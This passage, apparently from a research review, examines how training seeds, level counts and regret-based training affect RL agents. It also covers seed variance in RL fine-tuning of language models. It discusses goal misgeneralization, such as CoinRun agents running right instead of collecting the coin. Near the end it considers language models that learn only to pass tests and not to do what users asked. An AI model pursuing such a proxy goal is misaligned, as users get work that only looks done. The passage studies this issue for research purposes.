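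Shape usually influenced the rankings more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence. Preferences from earlier training also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds.

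To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model that contains no maze and no neural network. It describes an agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training on each goal would change them. The value of an object depends on the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises the goal's value until it reaches a ceiling. If all values start at zero, then after training on one goal $g$, another object $x$ has the value

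$$V(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} \times \frac{x^{\top} M g}{g^{\top} M g}$$

Here $g$ and $x$ are lists of ten entries, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The table $M$ shows how strongly training on one feature raises the value of another, and $1/\tau$ is the ceiling. Brown and Young estimated a single $M$ and $\tau$ for all 298 agents. In $M$, the entry for cross with itself is 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. The estimated ceiling is 1.43.

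The formula reproduces the difference between the red cross and the red diamond.

| Training goal | Value of a blue object of the same shape | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Red diamond | 0.60 | 0.68 |

It also shows why earlier goals interfere with later ones. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. A second stage of training on the red cross only has to raise that value to 1.43, about 58 percent of the increase needed from zero. The agent therefore learns less about crosses than one trained only on the red cross, as Brown and Young observed.

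They scored predictions by a measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that is zero when the predicted choices match the observed ones exactly.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model using only the most recent goal | 0.204 |
| Model using all goals but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Scores calculated from each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

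The bottom row shows the best result that any single ranking per agent can achieve. It uses the choices themselves, so it is not a prediction. The full model covers about 79 percent of the distance from guessing to that limit. It did almost as well on training histories not used to estimate $M$ and $\tau$, with an error of 0.153. Order had little effect on average, but it noticeably changed the outcome when the two goals shared a feature.

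Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they did not measure seed effects, though they argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for this. Their model's prediction errors still put a rough limit on seed effects. If two runs with the same history usually ended with very different preferences, a model given only the history could not predict them well. On average, the seed can therefore account for no more than the remaining 21 percent, and part of that comes from the model's assumption that an object's value is a simple sum over its features.

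A limit on the average effect does not rule out a large effect in a few cases. Most of the 276 pairs offer no close choice, and one agent like Agent-439 among 298 would hardly change the total. The study also left out the situation in which Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw the most disagreement, where a yellow line gives agents a choice between colour grids. Red, green and blue objects each use a single grid, so no goal in the study involved that choice.

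### What bias settles and what chance settles

The two maze studies seem to conflict on shape and colour, but they used different networks and objects. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is right, agents that could detect both a line and a gem usually went to the line, so shape may have mattered in that study too. Both studies are consistent with the idea that runs learn to follow the same cue when it is easier for the network to learn than another, and that the seed determines which cue a run follows when two are about equally easy.

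On this account, the agents' strong attraction to crosses, the running to the right in CoinRun and the lasting effect of earlier goals all look predictable, as does the average agent's ranking of objects it has never met. The choice between the red and green grids looks arbitrary, and so do rare agents such as Agent-439. But whether the agents split was partly predictable from the backgrounds. On the red-line test, nearly all the agents behaved alike with patterned backgrounds, while they split with black ones.

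Large differences between seeds therefore suggest that two solutions were closely matched. Similar behavior across seeds doesn't show that the agents learned the intended goal, since the CoinRun agents consistently learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

Nobody has yet trained the same set of agents under both designs. A good first test would train Brown and Young's 12 single-goal agents with 20 seeds each and add a yellow goal. If the account is right, the 20 red-cross agents should rank objects almost identically, and the 20 agents trained on a yellow object should differ in whether they prefer red or green.

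## Whether more and better-chosen training levels make seeds agree

An agent trained on ten mazes can memorize ten routes, but one trained on ten thousand has to learn something more general. Training on more levels might therefore also lead different runs to learn the same thing. Researchers usually test agents on unseen levels, and their scores rise with the number of training levels. It is less clear whether two runs with equal scores on unseen levels have learned the same thing.

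### Perfect training scores and poor test scores

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect objects in a 9 by 9 room. The agent earned 1 point for each of two diamonds and lost 1 point for touching either of two hazards. Picking up a key earned 0.1 points and ended the episode, so the highest possible return was 2.1. The team compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of the room, with dense networks, in which every unit receives every input.

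| Training levels | Training return, both networks | Unseen levels, convolutional | Unseen levels, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Every group earned the maximum in training, but returns on unseen levels ranged from below zero to the maximum. These returns depended on both the type of network and the number of training levels. An object's value in this game does not depend on its location, which probably favours convolutional networks because they process every location the same way.

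In a harder maze with tunnels, an agent trained on 10 levels took a near-optimal route through one of those levels. In an unseen maze, it picked up one nearby object and then stayed around its starting corner, bumping into walls, until its 200 steps ran out.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an agent can memorize. In each training level, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a 50 percent chance and kept the result fixed for that level. A diamond could be worth +1 in one level and -1 in another, so no general rule could earn a high return. The convolutional agents still averaged 2.1 on 100 such levels, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000, but scored below zero on unseen levels.

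At the time, many researchers tested agents on their training levels and added randomness to catch memorization, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. Zhang and colleagues found that this check did not work. When a repeated action pushed an agent one square off its route, the agent stepped back and carried on, so even agents that failed on unseen levels kept high scores.

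The experiment does not show how much the training seed contributes. For each setting, the team ran 20 training jobs with randomly chosen network sizes, learning rates and exploration bonuses, and reported those with the highest training returns, partly to filter out unlucky starts. This mixes the effect of the seed with that of the hyperparameters and discards the worst runs.

### Seeds and level counts in CoinRun

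Cobbe and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects in CoinRun. For both a small three-layer network and a deeper one, they trained five agents with identical settings at each of nine training-set sizes. They drew new training levels for every run and scored the final agents over 10,000 episodes. For six of the sizes, the table gives the average score, on a scale with a maximum near 100, and the standard deviation across the five runs.

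| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 ± 0.1 | 66.8 ± 1.1 | 99.4 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 1.9 |
| 500 | 97.9 ± 0.5 | 70.5 ± 0.6 | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 80.3 ± 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 ± 0.7 | 75.6 ± 0.3 | 97.8 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 ± 1.1 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 97.3 ± 1.0 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 ± 0.8 | 87.6 ± 0.8 | 98.0 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
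| Unlimited | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.9 | 98.1 ± 0.3 | 98.3 ± 0.2 |

Going from 100 to 16,000 levels raised the deeper network's score on unseen levels by 31 points. At 500 levels, changing the network made a difference of about 10 points. The standard deviation between runs never exceeded 2.3 points. Five runs can underestimate a standard deviation by a factor of nearly three, but the number of levels would still matter far more than the seed. The variation between runs also reflects which training levels were drawn, so initial weights and exploration probably account for only part of it.

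Training on more levels brought the deeper network's runs closer together but had little effect on the small network's. For the deeper network, the standard deviation on unseen levels averaged 1.7 points over the three smallest training sets and 0.4 over the three largest. For the small network, it went from 0.8 to 0.7. The deeper network's agents had little room to differ because they solved almost every level. With unlimited training levels, their standard deviation was 0.16, and testing an agent on 10,000 random levels would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.13.

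Cobbe and colleagues also trained three runs for each number of training levels on two other games. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the squares around it, the score on unseen mazes rose from 68.1 with 1,000 levels to 99.1 with 128,000, and the spread fell from 1.3 to 0.3. The opposite happened in CoinRun-Platforms, where several coins are scattered across a larger level.

| Training levels | Training score | Unseen levels | Standard deviation, unseen |
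|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 1.0 |

The generalization gap had closed by 25,600 levels, but the spread between runs kept growing. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the agents were still learning when Cobbe and colleagues stopped them after 2 billion steps. An agent with unlimited levels needed about 6 billion steps to level off at a score of 20. Even so, runs can still differ in skill after the gap closes.

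Two agents with the same average score may also succeed on different levels. Reveron-Fonseca's memory-free agents differed more in which levels they solved than in how many. The CoinRun paper reports only averages and standard deviations, which don't show whether its agents differed in the same way.

When a lab can't generate more levels, changes to the training method can still narrow the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels. Using 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved scores on unseen levels by penalizing large weights, covering random rectangles of the image, and normalizing activations within each batch. Combining all three helped only slightly more than the best one alone. Making the agent take occasional random actions helped more than any of the three. Zhang and colleagues saw only small gains from similar randomness, perhaps because many of their tests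 used random rewards, which left the agent nothing general to learn.

### Procgen and NetHack

Cobbe and colleagues later trained agents on the 16 Procgen games, with four runs at each training-set size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game. In many games the training score also rose once the training set passed a certain size, although a larger set is harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues think easier levels teach skills that help on harder ones, provided the agent learns something that carries over between levels.

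The Procgen agents that trained on levels in one fixed order learned almost nothing that carried over to a random order, but they had seen very few levels. Every episode started on the same level and ended at the first failure, and the agents rarely got past the twentieth level. Zhang and colleagues' smallest training set was close to that size, and the agents trained on it also failed on unseen levels.

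Atari games have a similar fixed structure, so the studies that trained agents on Atari 100 times measured how much runs differ on the training game. This may be quite different from how much they differ on new levels.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) reports a similar test on a much richer game. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with more than 50 floors and hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and it generates a new dungeon from each seed. The team trained agents on limited sets of seeds, either to find the stairs to the next floor or to maximize the in-game score, and tested them on 100 other seeds. On both tasks, test performance rose steadily with the number of training seeds, and the gap between training and test performance became narrow at about 1,000 seeds.

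The agents had not mastered the game, despite the narrow gap. In the main experiments, where every episode used a new dungeon, agents playing a monk found the stairs 77 percent of the time and reached only floor 5.4 on average when playing for score. Agents that die on the early floors see only a small part of the game's variety, which may explain why 1,000 dungeons were enough. The test could also have missed a gap of a few points, because a 77 percent success rate over 100 dungeons has a standard error of about 4 points if the agent plays each one once.

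| Experiment | Runs at each training-set size | New training levels for each run | Levels needed for a small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, empty room | 20, with different settings | unclear | about 1,000 |
| CoinRun, deeper network | 5 | yes | about 8,000 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 3 | yes | about 6,400 |
| RandomMazes | 3 | yes | about 64,000 |
| Procgen | 4 | unclear | up to 10,000 |
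| NetHack | unclear | unclear | about 1,000 |

The number of levels needed varies more than sixtyfold between games, so a lab cannot reuse the number from another benchmark. Most of these experiments provide little information about how much seeds differ, because the Procgen and NetHack results appear as averaged curves and none of the papers lists the scores of individual runs.

### What ten runs of each method showed on Procgen

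Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed published comparisons on Procgen using individual runs of PPO and five newer methods, with ten runs of each on the easy versions of all 16 games. For each claimed improvement, they calculated the chance that a run of the new method would outscore a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. This chance would be 50 percent if the two methods were equally good.

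Several of the claimed improvements were only 50 to 70 percent likely. UCB-DrAC had been reported as an improvement on PLR but had a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating it, so if anything it was slightly worse. The team also found that a few games dominated the usual summary, which divides each score by PPO's and averages the results.

A 60 percent chance is a small advantage. If both methods' scores on one game follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages differ by 0.36 standard deviations, and confirming that difference would take about 120 runs of each method. Pooling 16 games reduces the number of runs needed, but a method could also reach 60 percent by winning clearly on some games and losing on others.

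On the reporting view, the main lesson of the experiments on unseen levels is that differences between runs are often as large as the improvements papers report. Publishing the individual scores from ten runs makes this visible. Agarwal and colleagues released the runs behind their analysis for others to use.

### Why more levels of the same kind do not settle the goal

No level that CoinRun's generator can build distinguishes collecting the coin from running right, so a skilled agent would score about 98 on unseen levels whichever it had learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, more than six times as many as Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network needed to reduce the generalization gap to 0.3 points, yet the agents still ran past the coin when it was moved.

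Drawing more levels from the same generator does not change the share that are distinguishing. If 1 percent of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a training set of 1,000 mazes contains about 10 of them and a set of 100,000 contains about 1,000. In both cases, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 percent of the available return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about ordinary training, which tries to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so the theorem allows it to stop anywhere within a margin ε of the best possible average, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, some policy within the margin pursues the unintended goal perfectly. When this policy is tested after training on a mix with a larger share β of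 distinguishing levels, it falls short of the best possible return by more than β × C, where C is the minimum loss that makes a level count as distinguishing.

For example, if 1 percent of training mazes are distinguishing, a corner-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop with this policy. If every maze after training is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.8.

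The theorem shows only that the training objective allows such a policy. Whether a run finds it depends on inductive bias and chance, so the seed may matter.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to change which levels the agent trains on. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return it misses out on there:

$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

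Here V is the expected return under the intended goal. In minimax regret training, an adversary, which is a program that selects levels, picks the mix of levels on which the policy's regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimize that regret. If the policy goes to the corner, the adversary can fill training with mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

The team proved that any policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective also falls at most ε short of the best possible return on any mix of levels it meets after training. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy can see the whole level, so a perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on its worst mix, and so on every mix. The designer therefore does not need to know which unintended goal to guard against.

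The guarantee requires an adversary that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct on those levels. A designer who never thought about cheese away from the corner may also have written a reward that is wrong there.

### What the experiments found

The team tested ordinary and adversarial training in three grid-world mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. The last column gives the share at which ordinary training began to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

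| Task | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Ordinary training generated new levels throughout, but its agents still learned the unintended goal when few levels distinguished it from the intended one. They pursued it skillfully, earning a high return on distinguishing levels when scored on the unintended goal. Training for much longer helped only slightly on the dish task. The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on the game. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels was enough.

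Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two kinds of adversary.

- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret. It alternates between checking newly generated levels, which may replace stored ones, and training the agent on the store.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the changed versions that have high regret.

Both need an estimate of the best possible return on a level. In practice, this is the highest return the agent has achieved there. As an ideal case, the team also solved each maze exactly with a graph algorithm.

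In the corner task, every adversarial method produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded on all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. In nearly every case, the adversaries trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts.

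Prioritized replay did not help when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, because it cannot store a level that the generator never produces. ACCEL also failed in this case, because the team had restricted its edits so that they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the team lifted that restriction, ACCEL produced correct agents even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

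The other failure came from estimating regret in the keys task. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return on them by luck. If an agent has always wasted time on extra keys, its best return on such a level is no better than usual, and the estimated regret is close to zero even though the true regret is large. ACCEL then neglected the levels the agent needed and did worse than ordinary training. Using exact regret fixed this, but few tasks outside simple mazes come with a way to calculate the best possible return.

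These results support the repair view, because a change in training corrected the goal while the reward and network stayed the same. They also support the underspecification view's diagnosis, because the repair worked by adding information that the original levels lacked.

### Whether the agents agreed across seeds

The experiments do not settle whether adversarial training makes seeds agree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plotted the average return over seeds with a band of one standard error, not the returns of individual runs. Close to a threshold, an average return of 0.5 could mean that all the agents reach the cheese half the time, or that half of them always reach it and the other half always go to the corner. The standard error would be about 0.19 if eight agents split evenly between returns of 0 and 1, and much smaller if all eight behaved alike, but the individual returns would show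 the difference directly.

The team examined one corner-task agent for each method, the first of eight seeds. They kept the maze's walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese to 122 different positions. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels reached the cheese from a larger share of these positions. An intermediate average can therefore come from agents that each follow the intended goal in part of the maze. Repeating this test on all eight seeds would show whether they fail at the same positions.

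### Testing competence and testing goals

Unseen levels from the training generator test whether an agent is competent, but they test its goal only to the extent that the generator produces levels that distinguish between goals. When such levels are rare, variation between runs hides the difference in scores. If 1 percent of the test mazes are distinguishing, a perfectly skilled corner-seeker scores at most 1 point out of 100 below a cheese-seeker. The standard deviation between CoinRun runs was often about that size. By the power formula, detecting a 1-point difference would take 16 runs of each kind of agent if the standard deviation were 1 point, and 63 if it were 2.

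The same two agents could differ by nearly 100 points on distinguishing levels alone, and a single run of each would be enough to tell them apart. A researcher who tests on a mixed set should therefore report results for the two kinds of level separately.

Passing such a test rules out only the unintended goal that its levels distinguish from the intended one. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner can be used to detect an agent that heads for the corner, but not to determine which colour grid an agent uses to find the cheese. Testing that would take mazes in which the goal changes colour, and a designer would have to think of the possibility first or use an adversary able to generate such mazes.

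## Whether runs differ less when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model

Nearly every agent described so far started as a network with random weights and learned one game or control task. Developers of a language model first train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which is called pretraining, and then usually fine-tune it on worked examples of the task. Reinforcement learning comes last and adjusts a network that can already do part of the task. The policy assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, an episode is one answer or one series of commands typed into a computer, and the reward often comes from a program that checks the result.

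Two common algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, compare several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts from each attempt's reward. A correct attempt scores 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 and an incorrect one scores 0 − 3/7 = −0.43, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on hard competition maths and got no signal on about 70 percent of its steps.

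Starting from a pretrained language model could narrow the spread between runs. Runs that start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, at first solve mostly the same problems, so they learn from mostly the same ones. Early luck matters less than it does for an agent that starts from scratch, such as a simulated mouse that may or may not find the cheese by chance. Training can also be very short, which leaves small differences less time to grow.

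The starting point affects the result. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, trained agents to fix bugs and solve other tasks through a computer terminal. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 35.7 percent of 100 software bugs if it had first been fine-tuned on worked examples, and 1.0 percent if it had not. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models trained to locate items on a computer screen, also reports that a 2-billion-parameter model without preliminary fine-tuning mostly produced answers in the wrong format early on and never exceeded 30 percent accuracy.

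### Three near-identical runs of an 8B model

Raoof and colleagues then trained the 8B agent three times from one fine-tuned checkpoint, using the same algorithm and the same short Python problems. The three runs' average scores on the core benchmarks ranged from 20.2 to 21.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On benchmarks kept out of development, including medical and financial tasks, their averages ranged from 26.5 to 28.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

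The runs differed in more than their random seeds. One used a different learning rate, and the team saved the models at different training steps. Both differences could widen the spread, while the shared checkpoint should narrow it. It is unclear which learning rate the other two runs used, because one appendix lists a rate as the standard and another lists the same rate as the exception.

Much of the spread on individual benchmarks looks like evaluation noise. When the team tested its main model twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Scores from different runs differed by 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks.

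Noise from testing may account for the whole spread in the averages. On the three benchmarks used for development, the runs averaged 21.7, 21.2 and 19.7 percent, a standard deviation of 1.06. The reported standard errors imply that testing alone gives each average an uncertainty of about 0.95 points, so a single model tested three times would have shown nearly the same spread. A difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is harder to attribute to noise. One run scored 13.5 percent and another 8.6, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors, although one such gap among nine comparisons is not very surprising.

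The replicates help interpret the paper's ranking of eight sources of training problems, each tried in one run. If the standard deviation between runs is about 1.06 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. The best source led the next by 4.3 points, which is probably a real difference. Four of the others scored between 15.1 and 15.6 percent, and their order could easily change in a second run.

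The main run's average reward peaked at about 0.51 near step 35 of 48, then fell to 0.14 as about 80 percent of attempts ran out of time. The replicates do not show whether this collapse would recur. If it happens in only some runs, the step at which a lab saves its model could matter more than the seed.

### Other replications with three seeds

Cleaner seed experiments from the same year also report small spreads. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version called VEPO, using three seeds each on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each score is the accuracy averaged over 32 attempts per problem on six maths benchmarks. GRPO's standard deviation across seeds was 0.46 points for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one, and VEPO beat it by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six comparisons.

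In *WinDOM*, three GRPO runs started from the same checkpoint, and the seed determined which training examples were used, their order, and the random sampling of answers. Accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points on screens like those in training, and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks. The spread was therefore no larger on unfamiliar tasks, whereas in Raoof and colleagues' experiment it was slightly larger on them.

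*LODESTAR* (2026) separates the effect of the seed from other sources of randomness. It uses reinforcement learning to train a component that shapes the prompts given to a fixed language model. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.54 points across three runs that grouped and ordered the same questions differently. Repeating one run with the same data changed its score by 0.10 points, because of sampling and the order in which parallel processors add numbers. A single repeat gives only a rough estimate of this remaining variation.

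The results are less steady in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO and a variant called Cue-GRPO. The paper used test problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Training seed | GRPO, first try | Cue-GRPO, first try | GRPO, within 256 tries | Cue-GRPO, within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
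| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

GRPO scored higher than Cue-GRPO on the first try with two of the three seeds, but Cue-GRPO scored higher within 256 tries with all three. The percentages fit a test of 90 problems, so GRPO's runs solved 39, 43 and 40 of them at least once. On a test that small, solving four more problems raises the score by over 4 points.

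Seed 42 was the paper's main experiment, and it gave Cue-GRPO both its best scores and its largest lead. The main run also had the best average score of three in Raoof and colleagues' replicates, and the highest accuracy of three in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to judge what they know. By chance alone, the main run would be the best in all three papers about once in 27 times. Researchers often adjust settings while watching one run, or choose a method because one run did well, and either habit would make later runs look slightly worse. Three papers are too few to show that main runs commonly do best.

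The same two seeded comparisons suggest that pairing runs by seed could reduce the compute needed to compare methods. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the difference between GRPO and VEPO runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of only 0.17 points on the smaller model, compared with about 0.75 expected if the runs were independent. Pairing did not help in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world. It may work better when both methods start from the same checkpoint, but three pairs are too few to establish that.

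The power formula turns these spreads into the number of runs of each method needed to detect a 2-point gain.

| Source | Score | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Six maths benchmarks, GRPO | about 0.45 | 1 |
| *WinDOM* | Screens like those in training | about 0.5 | 1 |
| *LODESTAR* | Five question sets | 0.54 | 2 |
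| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, GRPO, first try | 0.6 | 2 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Core benchmarks | 0.8 | 3 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Benchmarks kept out of development | 1.0 | 4 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, GRPO, within 256 tries | 2.3 | 21 |

The smallest counts are too optimistic, because each standard deviation comes from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The figures also don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Cobbe and colleagues' deeper CoinRun networks started from random weights, and with 8,000 or more training levels their runs also had a standard deviation of 1 point or less on unseen levels.

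### Where the figure of 99 runs comes from

Verma's book gives a very different standard deviation between seeds, about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With the same power formula, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Raoof and colleagues' main run used 24 GPUs for about 46 hours, so comparing two methods at that scale with 99 runs each would take about 25 years of GPU time.

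Verma stresses that the formula needs the spread between independent training runs, not between tests. The chapter says the 0.05 was measured this way but does not list the runs. A table in the book's appendix gives scores for eight models on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, mostly with four seeds per model, and the spread there seems to reflect evaluation noise. Two of the eight are base models that had no reinforcement learning, so their standard deviations of 0.041 and 0.032 cannot come from reinforcement learning seeds. The average standard deviation over all eight models is 0.055, close to the 0.05 in the formula.

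In the book's example of reducing variance, Verma reports that one way of storing the model's weights cut the required number of seeds from 56 to about 7, a factor of 8. This fits the same table, where the two versions of the 32B model have standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.029, a variance ratio of 8.6.

If the 0.05 does come from this table, the 99 would be the number of times to test each model, not to train it, and repeating a test takes much less compute than retraining. One AIME problem out of 30 counts for 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 5 points is about one and a half problems. Verma retracted an earlier claim for this reason. One of the two 32B versions had led by 6.7 points, or two problems, on a single seed, but it trailed by 2.5 points over four seeds.

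A single three-run study does not rule out a standard deviation of 5 points, because three runs would show 0.8 or less about 2.5 percent of the time even if the true value were 5. But several studies found spreads near 1 point or below, which makes 5 unlikely for averages over large benchmarks. A lab could still need dozens of runs on a small test or on a task where some runs fail outright.

### Runs that do not share a checkpoint

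Experiments that repeat only the last training stage leave out the variation from fine-tuning, and perhaps from pretraining, that would appear if a lab repeated its whole procedure. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* reports accuracies of 67.2, 67.7 and 69.2 percent on trivia questions for three seeds of its last training stage, all starting from the same result of the earlier stages. The paper warns that these figures do not measure how much the full procedure varies.

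Fine-tuning results can vary considerably between runs even when training starts from a pretrained model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard language-understanding tasks, without reinforcement learning, using five seeds. On the three tasks it reports as most variable, the standard deviations were about 3.5 to 4.3 points (variances of 12 to 18).

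*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe and changed only the seed. The seed set the initial weights of a small add-on network and the order of the data, which suggests that this was supervised fine-tuning. In tests the model always chose its most likely next word, so any spread in the results came from training. This variation was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small to tell from noise.

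The choice of checkpoint can also limit what reinforcement learning achieves. In *WinDOM*, a model that had been fine-tuned until it stopped improving did not recover with longer reinforcement learning, so a good seed for the last stage may not make up for a poor checkpoint.

### Behaviour outside the training tasks

All of these replications compare scores, so they do not show whether runs with equal scores behave alike in situations that training did not cover. Agents trained from the same checkpoint can behave differently. Raoof and colleagues trained two agents from one checkpoint, the first on the Python problems and the second on tasks in the style of freelance jobs. On test tasks, the first agent issued 31 percent more commands than the starting model and wrote more than twice as much reasoning, while the second issued 8 percent fewer commands and wrote 42 percent less. A language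 model compared each agent's attempts with the starting model's in 30 pairs, and rated the first agent's attempt better in 25 pairs and the second agent's in 22. The two agents differed because of their training tasks, and the team did not compare these habits between its replicates.

Verma reports that GRPO on all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model raised its AIME score from 10 to 20 percent when it always chose its most likely next word, but lowered it from 45.8 to 22.2 percent when it reasoned at length before answering, with some randomness in the wording. The first test alone would not have revealed this loss. A second model, trained in the same way but with less precise arithmetic, rose to 26.7 percent on the first test and fell to 35.0 percent on the second. Both models gained on the first test and lost on the second, but two models and a 30-problem test are not enough to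 estimate how much the loss would vary between seeds.

The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were equally competent but still went to different objects. A comparable test for language models would take many runs from one checkpoint, all equally good at passing a program's tests, and give them tasks where passing the tests and doing what the user asked require different actions. The replications above did not run such a test. Their narrow spread would look the same whether every run did what the user asked, every run only learned to pass the tests, or some runs did each. Pretraining gives all the runs the same inductive bias, which could make them agree, but they might agree on the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did.

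## What a seed study can show about one trained agent

An average over seeds describes a training method, but a user usually gets one agent from one run. If a method produces a working robot controller in 90 percent of runs, a factory that installs one controller may still get one that doesn't work.

The three views lead to different advice for the factory. On the reporting view, researchers judge the algorithm, and each agent is only a sample of its output. If the repair view is right and better training can make runs nearly identical, testing one agent is about as good as testing them all. On the underspecification view, equally successful agents can still behave differently, so the factory has to test the one it will install.

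### The average and the range of agents

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The average return was about −425, but the most common return was about −450, and a smaller group of agents earned about −250. A confidence interval for the mean of 1,000 runs would be very narrow, but that mean is not typical of either group.

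Patterson and colleagues suggest using a tolerance interval for statements about individual agents. This is a range that contains a chosen share of all agents with a chosen level of confidence. As a researcher adds runs, a confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, whereas a tolerance interval settles at the true range for that share of agents.

A researcher who trains 29 agents can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of future agents will do no worse than the worst of the 29. If more than 10 percent of all possible agents would score below that worst agent, then all 29 must have come from the top 90 percent, which happens with a probability of at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. Making the same claim about 99 percent of future agents takes 299 runs.

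### How one agent's scores vary from game to game

A single trained agent's scores can also vary widely from game to game. When Clary and colleagues had their PPO agents play Breakout 100 times each, the scores covered nearly the full range possible on the game's first level. The mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games by the ten agents, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points. The standard error shows how precisely the mean is known, but it is almost no help in predicting the score of the next game.

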